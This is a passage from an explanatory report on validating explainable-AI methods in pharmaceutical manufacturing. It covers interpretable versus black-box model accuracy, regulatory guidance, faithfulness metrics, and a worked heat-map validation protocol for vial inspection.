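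The simplest models do worse in newer benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025), which ranks methods by Elo rating, gives its tuned linear model 919 and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, 1,532. By the formula in *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point gap means that the stronger method should win 91% of comparisons, so this 613-point gap means about 97%. The differences in error were also sizeable. The best method's error on each dataset was on average 31% lower than the linear model's, but only 8% lower than LightGBM's. If a linear model's dissolution predictions were typically off by 3 points, a 31% cut would reduce the error to about 2.1 points.

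The best opaque models have improved further since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tabular foundation model, a network that is trained in advance on artificial tables and predicts new cases by reading labelled examples. It scored 1,676, on a scale that again puts a standard random forest at 1,000, but ranked only 11th out of 99. A drug maker that used such a model would also have to keep the labelled examples under change control, because the predictions depend on them.

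Other interpretable models can do better than a linear formula, however. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1 score, which combines the share of actual positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On one dataset, logistic regression, the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, came within 0.015 of the tree ensemble XGBoost. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932. A company that tried only logistic regression on that dataset could have wrongly concluded that no interpretable model came close to XGBoost.

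In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at classification. The methods that search for the smallest model took much longer to train, but a drug maker can easily accommodate the extra time. The study compares interpretable models only with each other, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using one. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when complex interactions dominate the data but stay competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

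Many process datasets are small, and three medical studies are closer to them in size. Each compared logistic regression with XGBoost by AUROC, here the chance that a model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it:

- *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* predicted which emergency patients would become critically ill. XGBoost was ahead by 0.015, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.040.
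- *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* reports 0.881 for logistic regression and 0.885 for XGBoost. It warns that with 78 patients it could not reliably have detected a difference below about 0.031, so the models may not be equally good.
- *Clinical and radiographic factors associated with surgical approach selection* reports 0.865 for logistic regression, 0.917 for XGBoost and 0.958 for a random forest. The figures imply a test set of about 20 patients. In cross-validation, which uses the data more fully, the random forest's lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.093 to 0.036.

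The hip study's team then chose XGBoost over the more accurate random forest, partly because of its SHAP analysis. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, LASSO performed about as well as XGBoost, but the team chose XGBoost, again citing SHAP as one advantage. This is close to what Rudin feared, because the explanation module became one reason to choose a model that needs explaining.

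Most of this evidence comes from outside drug making, so a company has to run the comparison on its own data. EMA already expects something like this from companies that want to use a black box, and Rudin proposed a similar rule. Under her milder proposal, anyone who introduces a black box should also report how accurate interpretable models were, which would add perhaps a page to a validation report.

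The test must include enough batches to show whether the interpretable model is accurate enough. Suppose a network and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) classify the same 400 batches. On 14 batches only the network is right, and on 8 only the EBM is. The network is 1.5 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 3.8. A company willing to lose up to 2 points of accuracy by using the EBM would need to test more batches before choosing, because the interval extends past that limit.

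A larger loss of accuracy may also be acceptable for some decisions than for others. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., 2021) opposes a requirement for post-hoc explanations, but HealthExec quotes Babic and colleagues as preferring interpretable models where people need a fair procedure, even if those models are somewhat less accurate. That preference could apply to a model that decides which trial participants go home early, but it hardly applies to decisions about tablets.

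### Images and molecules

Babic and colleagues note that people consider black boxes better for data with very many dimensions, such as images and genetic data. Lang, Cui and colleagues (2026) find in *Spatial AI in cancer* that classical statistics often fail in tissue analysis because they rely on hand-designed features, while deep networks learn their own. Vial inspection has the same difficulty, because no one can write a short formula that detects a crack from 50,000 pixel values.

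Rudin acknowledges that deep learning leads on images, and describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's throat. It was about as accurate as the black boxes it was based on. A version for vials could show the reviewer that a region resembles the crack in a specific training vial. The network uses this comparison to classify the vial, so the explanation is not post hoc. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and the reviewer can't see whether the two regions match because of the crack or because of the lighting.

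A company could instead use a network only to measure cracks. The network outlines each crack, and a written rule rejects any vial with a crack longer than 0.2 mm. The network is still opaque, but engineers can check its measurements against those made with a microscope, and anyone can read the rule.

Molecules fall between tables and images. Chemists can turn a molecule into a table of fragment counts and physical properties, then use an interpretable model on it, but the table loses some information about how the fragments are arranged.

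### Canada's preference for explainable methods

Canada's Drug Agency, which assesses medicines for public drug plans, has nearly made a preference for explainable methods official. Its guidance, dated to July 2026 by Smart & Biggar's *Canada’s Drug Agency guidance document on use of AI methods*, covers using AI to extract facts from doctors' notes, scans and other unstructured records. Companies use these facts as evidence of how a treatment performs in ordinary care.

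McCool writes in *Canada’s Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA* that established, explainable non-AI methods should remain primary where they can give robust results. These methods include human abstraction, in which people read records and enter the facts in a table. AI may play a supplementary role if the company justifies using it and controls the risks.

Rudin would draw the line at whether people can understand the model, but the agency counts rule-based text software as AI even though people can read its rules, and it prefers methods without AI to any AI. The choice also depends on what counts as a robust method. At ten minutes a record, one person can read 200 records in a week, but 200,000 would take about 19 years. For the larger job, a company could have people read a random sample to measure the AI's errors.

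The agency also wants that kind of evidence. According to Mondaq, it says companies should test the AI on important subgroups, describe how the test data differ from the data they analyse, and work out how extraction errors could affect the result. So the agency puts explainable methods first but asks for tests where a company uses AI.

### The case for testing instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that today's explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They consider rigorous testing, both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere, a more direct way to achieve these aims, and they caution against requiring explanations.

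*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote) associates a similar view with the philosopher Alex London, among others, and describes the reasoning as an argument from consistency, which holds that medicine should judge models by the same standards of evidence as its other interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain, but trials showed that both drugs helped. Drug makers would find this argument hard to reject, since they may sell drugs whose mechanisms are also uncertain.

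Medicine has also suffered from explanations that were plausible but wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they thought taking more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Anyone who judged the operation by that rationale would have approved it, but trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

The argument for testing alone is strongest for vial inspection. A company can prepare vials with known defects and run them through the system repeatedly. If the model catches all 300 cracked vials in a test, the company can be 95% confident that the model misses no more than about 1% of vials like these. Deviation ratings are much harder to test. If one deviation in 500 is critical, a test on 1,000 deviations will include only about two critical ones, and experts may disagree on how to rate them.

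Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, dispute the comparison with medicines. They point out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because users of complex equipment need to understand how it can fail. A model is more like the machine than a tablet. Its inputs can change whenever somebody replaces a camera or a supplier, whereas an approved tablet keeps the same composition. A company that takes the comparison with medicines seriously should also copy what happens after approval, by using the model only for the purpose it was tested for and continuing to watch for harm.

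### Conditions nobody tested

A test provides little evidence about conditions it didn't include. Suppose a model catches 98% of cracked vials in its test, and a new supplier then provides 5% of the glass. If the model misses every crack in the new glass, its overall catch rate falls only to about 93%, and monitoring could take months to detect the drop. Cinà and colleagues make a similar complaint about clinical trials, which often enrol unrepresentative patients and go out of date.

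Post-hoc explanations don't fill this gap, because heat maps of the old vials don't show how the model will handle the new glass. An interpretable model does better, because an engineer can read what it will predict outside the tested range. If a formula subtracts one point of dissolution for every percent of moisture, the engineer can see what it will predict for a granulator that leaves 6% moisture, and ask whether a straight line is still realistic there. With a black box, the engineer can only try the combinations that come to mind. Neither model's prediction shows how the tablets will actually dissolve, so the company still has to make and test some.

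Holm thinks testing is insufficient for a different reason. A doctor who recommends removing both breasts owes the patient a reason, and "the model is usually right" isn't one. This argument is persuasive for treatment decisions that doctor and patient share, but making a batch of tablets involves no such decision. The nearest equivalent in GxP is the duty to investigate a failed batch, where the company needs to know why the model was wrong and its test results won't explain the error.

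### Explanations for finding faults

Some critics of explanation modules would keep them for developers. Ghassemi takes this view in a 2020 talk that the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises. She argues that explanations should help people audit and monitor models for flaws and bias, while doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. In her research, experts rated advice as less reliable if they thought it came from an AI, but the advice still influenced their decisions as much as it influenced novices'. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* also concludes that current methods can't give clinicians the reasons behind a prediction for one patient.

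The evidence mostly supports this division of labour. Explanations have exposed shortcuts during development, such as the reliance on message headers in the LIME experiment, but in most trials they helped reviewers catch few extra errors.

A wrong explanation also does less harm in development than in batch review. If a module flags ten suspicious features and seven are false alarms, developers can rule out the seven in a few short tests by removing or changing each feature and rerunning the model. A reviewer who believes one false explanation may release a bad batch. Developers still can't treat a clean set of explanations as proof that the model is sound, because a module can miss a real shortcut as well as flag a false one.

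Cinà and colleagues would give explanations a wider role. They agree that a highlighted patch of an image doesn't show what the model detected there, but they think a doctor can judge whether it makes sense for a prediction to depend on a patient's glucose and body weight. Users could then report odd cases to the developers. These reports could be valuable, but a user judging explanations this way would have accepted the false moisture explanation in the tablet example.

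Their point about images needs an exception too. The heat maps at the Siemens factory helped because they marked places the workers could inspect. A worker who follows the map to an empty socket and rejects the board can record the missing component as the reason, whatever the model computed.

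## How can an explanation module itself be validated?

A company can validate an explanation module as it would other GxP software, by writing down what the module is for and how it could fail, testing it against criteria set in advance, and keeping the records. Testing is the hard part because every measure of faithfulness has known weaknesses, and two measures can rank the same explanations differently. Heat maps of cracked vials are one of the easier cases because the company can crack the vials itself and so knows which area the map should highlight.

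### The intended use depends on the job

The statement that the module "explains the model's decisions" is too vague to test. A testable statement would be "when the model rejects a vial because of a crack, the heat map marks the crack within two seconds". The company can then list the ways the module could fail. Some are ordinary software faults, such as a mirrored map, a map left over from the previous vial, or a map for "particle" when the model rejected the vial for a crack. An operator could easily mistake any of these for a normal heat map.

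Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications*, separate a review by process experts before a model's release from the explanations that machine operators see in production. A drug maker needs different evidence for each of these jobs, and for investigations as well:

- At approval, the main risk is that the module misses a shortcut the model has learned. The company should test how often the module exposes a shortcut that somebody planted on purpose. Speed hardly matters.
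- In routine review, the module has to be right about single vials, fast enough for the line, and legible on the operator's actual screen. The company also has to measure whether operators catch more errors with it than without it.
- In an investigation, the module has to reproduce old explanations exactly. Investigators should then confirm the explanation by changing the suspect input and rerunning the model.

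A module that takes ten minutes per image could pass for investigations and still be useless on the line.

### The available tests and their weaknesses

For LIME and other surrogates, the usual test is how well the simple formula $g$ reproduces the core model $f$ on altered copies $z$ of the case:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

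Here $\pi(z)$ is the weight of each copy and $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the core model's outputs. A perfect fit scores 1. With equal weights, the linear formula for the eight tablet hybrids scores 0.91, but it misses the prediction for the batch under review by 2.5 points. A good fit also doesn't show that the surrogate uses the right inputs. In the dryer example, a surrogate that doubled the product temperature would score 1 on every real batch, even though the core model uses only the inlet temperature.

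Infidelity treats an attribution as a forecast of what happens when the inputs change. Sarpong and Commey give the formula, which comes from Yeh and colleagues:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The software subtracts a change $I$ from the inputs $x$, and $\phi$ holds the attributions. A lower score is better. In the example of the tablet model that responds only to press B, moisture is 1 for moist granules and 0 for normal ones. The false explanation assigns −10 to moisture and 0 to the press. If the software corrects only the moisture, this explanation implies a ten-point rise, but the prediction stays at 75%, so the squared error is 100. If the software changes only the press, the explanation implies no rise, but the prediction goes up by ten points, so the squared error is again 100. The faithful explanation scores 0 both times. However,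 the scores depend on which changes the tester chooses. If the test always changes moisture and press together, both explanations correctly imply a ten-point rise and score 0.

Deletion curves are the most common test for heat maps. The software removes parts of the image, starting with those the map marks most strongly, and records the model's score $d_k$ after $k$ removals. *LAYER* (2025), a study of medical images of lower back pain, computes the area under the curve as

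$$\text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{k-1}+d_k)$$

Suppose a vial image has four parts and a "cracked" score of 0.96. A map that ranks the crack first might give scores of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 as the software removes the parts in ranked order, for an area under the curve of 0.24. A map that ranks the crack third might give 0.94, 0.90, 0.12 and 0.05, for an area of 0.62. The first map is better because the score falls sooner. For an insertion curve, the software starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the parts back, so a larger area is better.

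Both curves depend on what replaces the missing parts. A grey square, for example, has sharp edges that a vial inspection model might classify as a crack. The curves also depend on the size of each step. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses the same step size for every explanation method, so that none benefits from its own resolution.

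Stability tests measure how much an explanation changes when it shouldn't. One is to rerun the module with 20 random seeds and count how often the top feature stays the same. Another is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation that any input change up to size $r$ can cause:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\;\|\phi(f,y)-\phi(f,x)\|$$

Software can try only a sample of these changes, so it will tend to underestimate the maximum. Photographing the same vial 20 times gives a realistic set of small changes. But a module that marked the neck of every vial would be perfectly stable, even if the core model did not use the neck. An unstable map can be faithful if the core model's output changes erratically near that image.

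A company can also check whether two explanation methods agree. They often don't, and Sarpong and Commey cite a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods explaining the same prediction. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, then comparing their baselines and their treatment of missing inputs, and then rerunning each with more samples. A disagreement is real only if it remains after these steps. Agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because both methods can be wrong in the same way.

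The most convincing test is to plant a feature and see whether the module finds it, as the molecular benchmarks do. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text by Bastings and colleagues, who put a shortcut into the training data, verified that the trained model used it rather than something else, and then checked whether the explanation ranked it near the top. *XAI-Units* (2025) similarly applies unit tests from programming to explanation methods. The weakness of planting a feature is that the company tests the module on a copy of the model trained with the shortcut, and a method that works on one network can fail on another that makes the same predictions.

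Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who relies on attributions report at least one measure of faithfulness, one of stability and one basic check such as the weight-randomisation test. That seems a sensible minimum, though the company still chooses which measures and checks to use.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

Some do, but often because they make the same kind of change to the input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One is infidelity. The others apply to an explanation that picks out a set $R$ of words or features:

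$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full input, $x^{R}$ keeps only the chosen features and $x^{\setminus R}$ leaves them out. A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the chosen features alone support the output, and high comprehensiveness, because the output suffers without them. Suppose a model scores an adverse-event report 0.95 for "serious", and two explanations each pick one word:

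| Word chosen | Score with only this word | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "infarction" | 0.90 | 0.80 | **0.05** | 0.15 |
| "hospitalised" | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.10 | **0.45** |

Each explanation scores better on one of two valid measures. "Infarction" alone comes closer to producing the result, while removing "hospitalised" changes the result more.

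*DocXEval* (2026) compared 17 metrics and 13 explanation methods on eight datasets of documents such as forms and receipts. Five of the faithfulness metrics ranked the methods in similar orders. These metrics include sufficiency, two measures based on perturbation curves, and the faithfulness estimate. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the faithfulness estimate as a score from −1 to 1 for how well attributions match the changes in the prediction when features change. The infidelity metric did not correlate with any other metric. It gave nearly every method the same score, so *DocXEval* calls it unsuitable for this setting.

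The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five metrics replace parts of the document with the same substitute values and so are not really independent tests. The explanation methods used those substitute values too. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how the output changes, ranked as the most reliable method overall, but the metrics test explanations in almost the same way that occlusion produces them.

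Changing the substitute values can change which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion rankings depended heavily on what replaced the missing pixels. They proved that this happens even with a linear model, where integrated gradients and occlusion are among the best possible methods if zeros replace the pixels, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad are among the best if the software adds random noise instead.

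For example, if a model computes $4a + b$, with $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0.9, setting $b$ to zero lowers the output by 0.9, while setting $a$ to zero lowers it by only 0.4. But reducing each input by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.4 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, so the order of importance reverses.

Insertion rankings were more stable in the same experiments, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on. A company that relies on either curve should at least repeat it with two or three replacements, such as a blur, the average colour and a patch of clean glass from the same vial.

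Developers can also design explanations to score well. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) directly optimises the insertion score minus the deletion score. This is reasonable if the score measures faithfulness well, but a vendor that does the same can't offer the score as independent evidence.

A company can choose between metrics by testing them. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses "diagnosticity", how often a metric scores a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. A company could take 100 vial images and pair each correct map with the map of a different vial, cracked somewhere else. A metric that scored the correct map higher in only 55 of the 100 pairs would be little better than chance.

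Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of measure should follow from what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Their example is the notice a US lender must send an applicant to explain why it refused a loan. In a batch investigation, the claim is usually that the model would have decided differently without some input, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. In vial inspection, each operator relies on one map at a time, so the company should count the maps that fail. An average score could hide several useless maps among many good ones.

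### An example protocol for a vial-inspection heat map

The numbers in this protocol are illustrative and do not come from any regulator. The module produces Grad-CAM maps for 224 by 224 pixel images, and its intended use is to show an operator where the crack is when the model rejects a cracked vial.

1. Write and approve the plan, including the pass criterion, the number of vials and the reasons for excluding one.
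2. Photograph good vials on the production line, have a technician crack them, and photograph them again. The vials should be new to the model, with cracks in different places and of different lengths. The images should also contain labels, reflections and bubbles, so that there is something else for the map to mark.
3. Have two experts outline each crack under a microscope without seeing the heat maps.
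4. Run the model on both photographs. Count a vial only if the model accepts it before the crack and rejects it afterwards. Report how many vials this excludes.
5. Apply the criterion to each map, and count passes and failures.
6. Repeat the scoring with maps from a copy of the network with random weights. If many of those pass, the criterion is too easy.

Photographing each vial before and after a technician cracks it gives evidence that the crack caused the model to reject it. Handling might also have caused the rejection, so the technician should handle ten more vials without cracking them, and the model should still accept those. Real cracks are also preferable to cracks drawn by software because PIC/S's draft Annex 22 advises against generated test data.

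The overlap criterion needs to account for the map's resolution. Overlap is commonly measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the defect divided by the total area they cover. For a crack 48 pixels long and 2 pixels wide, a perfectly placed map could still cover three cells of 16 by 16 pixels. The crack's area is 96 pixels and the map's is 768, so the IoU is only 0.125. A limit of 0.5 might be reasonable for large objects, but it would fail this map even though no map at that resolution could score higher.

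A more suitable criterion adds a margin of 16 pixels around the crack. The map passes if its hottest point and at least 60% of its total heat lie within this enlarged area. The area is 80 by 34 pixels, about 5% of the image, so a random map would put its hottest point there about once in 18 tries.

If all 59 vials pass, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the map passes for at least 95% of such vials. If the true pass rate were only 95%, the chance of 59 passes in a row would be

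$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.049,$$

which is just under 5%. With 58 vials it would be just over. The cases must be independent, so ten photographs of one crack do not count as ten cases.

If one of the 59 vials fails, the company can claim only about 92% reliability at the same confidence, or 95% reliability at about 80% confidence. To allow for one failure, it would have had to plan for 93 vials from the start. It can't test 59, see a failure and add another 34, because a map with a true pass rate of 95% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

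The smallest plan is also hard on good modules. The table shows how often a map with a true pass rate of 99% would succeed:

| Vials | Failures allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

All three plans support the same claim. A company that is fairly sure of its module but wants to avoid an unlucky result should pay for the extra vials.

### What a pass would not prove

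A technician using one tool probably makes similar cracks, and cracks from shipping or freezing may look different. The 95% claim applies only to cracks like those in the test, so particles and faulty seals need separate test vials.

The test also leaves out the model's errors, where an operator most needs help, because all 59 vials are ones the model classified correctly. When the model rejects a good vial, there is no crack to compare the map with, and a map that tends to mark edges might highlight a harmless scratch.

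The test also doesn't show that the heat map would expose a shortcut. The company could check this by training a copy of the model on images in which every reject has a small dark mark in one corner. It would erase the mark and rerun the copy to confirm that the copy relies on it, then see how often the heat maps for marked images point to that corner. This check wouldn't show whether the map exposes other kinds of shortcut, such as reliance on lighting.

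Finally, a 95% pass rate allows 50 bad maps in every 1,000 cracked vials, and the protocol doesn't test whether the other 950 maps help operators make better decisions.

### What industry guides advise

The main industry guide is the *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* (ISPE, 2025), which covers AI systems in all GxP areas. It applies the risk-based approach of GAMP, ISPE's long-running series on computerised systems, to AI.

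*New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025), written by the guide's leaders, summarises what the guide covers. It describes the guidance on explainable AI as support for people who work with AI in regulated processes, so the emphasis is on routine review. For testing, the guide combines performance indicators with human assessments of usability and suitability. It also covers supplier assessment, change management, monitoring with live data, and typical incidents and corrective actions. Most of this can apply directly to an explanation module. But usability and suitability are close to plausibility, and the summary does not mention a test of faithfulness, so a company should add one.

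Bioprocess Online's *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, an interview with two of the framework's leaders, says that a company retiring a model should keep the model, its inputs and its outputs traceable for later assessment, and should consider auxiliary functions such as explainable AI methods. A complaint about a vial can arrive after the company has retired the model that passed it. If the company has deleted the explanation module or can no longer run it, investigators have only the saved explanations.

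Guidance from outside the industry is also useful. ICO's *Task 3*, a checklist for organisations from the UK's data protection regulator, includes recording every model update and its effect on the outputs, and making clear who is responsible for validating explainability. A drug company could easily have no such person if data scientists own the module and the quality unit owns the inspection system. *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, a draft international specification, has chapters on what different stakeholders want from explanations and on explainability throughout a system's life cycle.

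### What to fix and record

Before validation, the company should fix everything that can change an explanation:

- the version of the core model, the module and the software libraries they use;
- the background data or baseline image, saved as a file and not only described;
- the random seed, the exact output being explained and the module's other settings;
- the colour scale and any threshold below which the display shows nothing.

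The last item matters because stretching every map to the full colour range makes a very weak response look as strong as a clear one.

Each saved explanation also needs a link to the decision it explains. The record would hold the image's unique number, the model's output, the time, the identifier of the approved configuration, and the map as the operator saw it. To check that the records are complete, the company could try to reproduce 20 old explanations every quarter. A failed attempt would reveal a missing setting before an investigator needs it.

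A drug maker still needs this information if a vendor supplies the module. Under the draft annex, the drug maker reviews the documentation whether it or a supplier did the work, and has measures to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the module's files with the approved one would detect such changes to the module.

A fingerprint can also protect a saved explanation, but it only shows that nobody has altered the explanation, not that it is correct. Moroke and Lebele add a fingerprint to the validity certificate in their supply-chain system. When they removed the whole certificate in a test, the error of the explanations did not change.

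### Which changes call for a retest

Under the draft annex, a company evaluates any change to the model, the system or the process, including the physical objects the model examines, and fully justifies a decision not to retest. Applied to the heat map, this could lead to the following rules:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained core model | The whole protocol, with new vials |
| New camera, lighting or type of glass | The whole protocol, with new images |
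| New baseline, network layer or explanation method | The whole protocol |
| Software update or new server | A comparison with stored maps, then the whole protocol if they differ |
| New colour scale or display threshold | The criterion on the displayed maps, and a test with operators |
| New use, such as particles | A new intended use and a new protocol |

The comparison with stored maps reruns the module on a fixed set of old images. The company might require the hottest point to stay in the same place and the share of heat near the crack to change by no more than two percentage points. This comparison is quick enough to run after every update, but it can't replace a test on new vials after the model is retrained, because the stored maps describe the old model.

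The company should also watch for unplanned changes. If the hottest point on the maps is usually on the body of the vial, but one week it is on the neck in half of them, then the glass, the model or the module has changed. This shift can appear even when the model classifies every vial correctly.

### What to tell the reviewer

An operator doesn't need the formula for Grad-CAM but does need to know what the map can and can't show. A card beside the screen could say:

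- The map shows which area raised the model's score for "cracked". It does not outline the crack, and it does not show evidence against one.
- In testing, the map marked the crack on all 59 vials. It could still miss as many as one crack in 20.
- We tested the map on cracks only. Ignore it for particles and seals.
- Look at the vial before you decide. If you can't see a crack where the map points, do not record the map as your reason for rejecting the vial.
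- An empty map does not mean that the vial is good.

The software could also withhold maps that are likely to be poor. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) studies how to reject low-quality explanations. An operator would then see "no reliable explanation" and inspect the whole vial. The company would need to test the rule for withholding maps and record how often it applies, because the vials without a map may well be the ones operators find hardest to judge.
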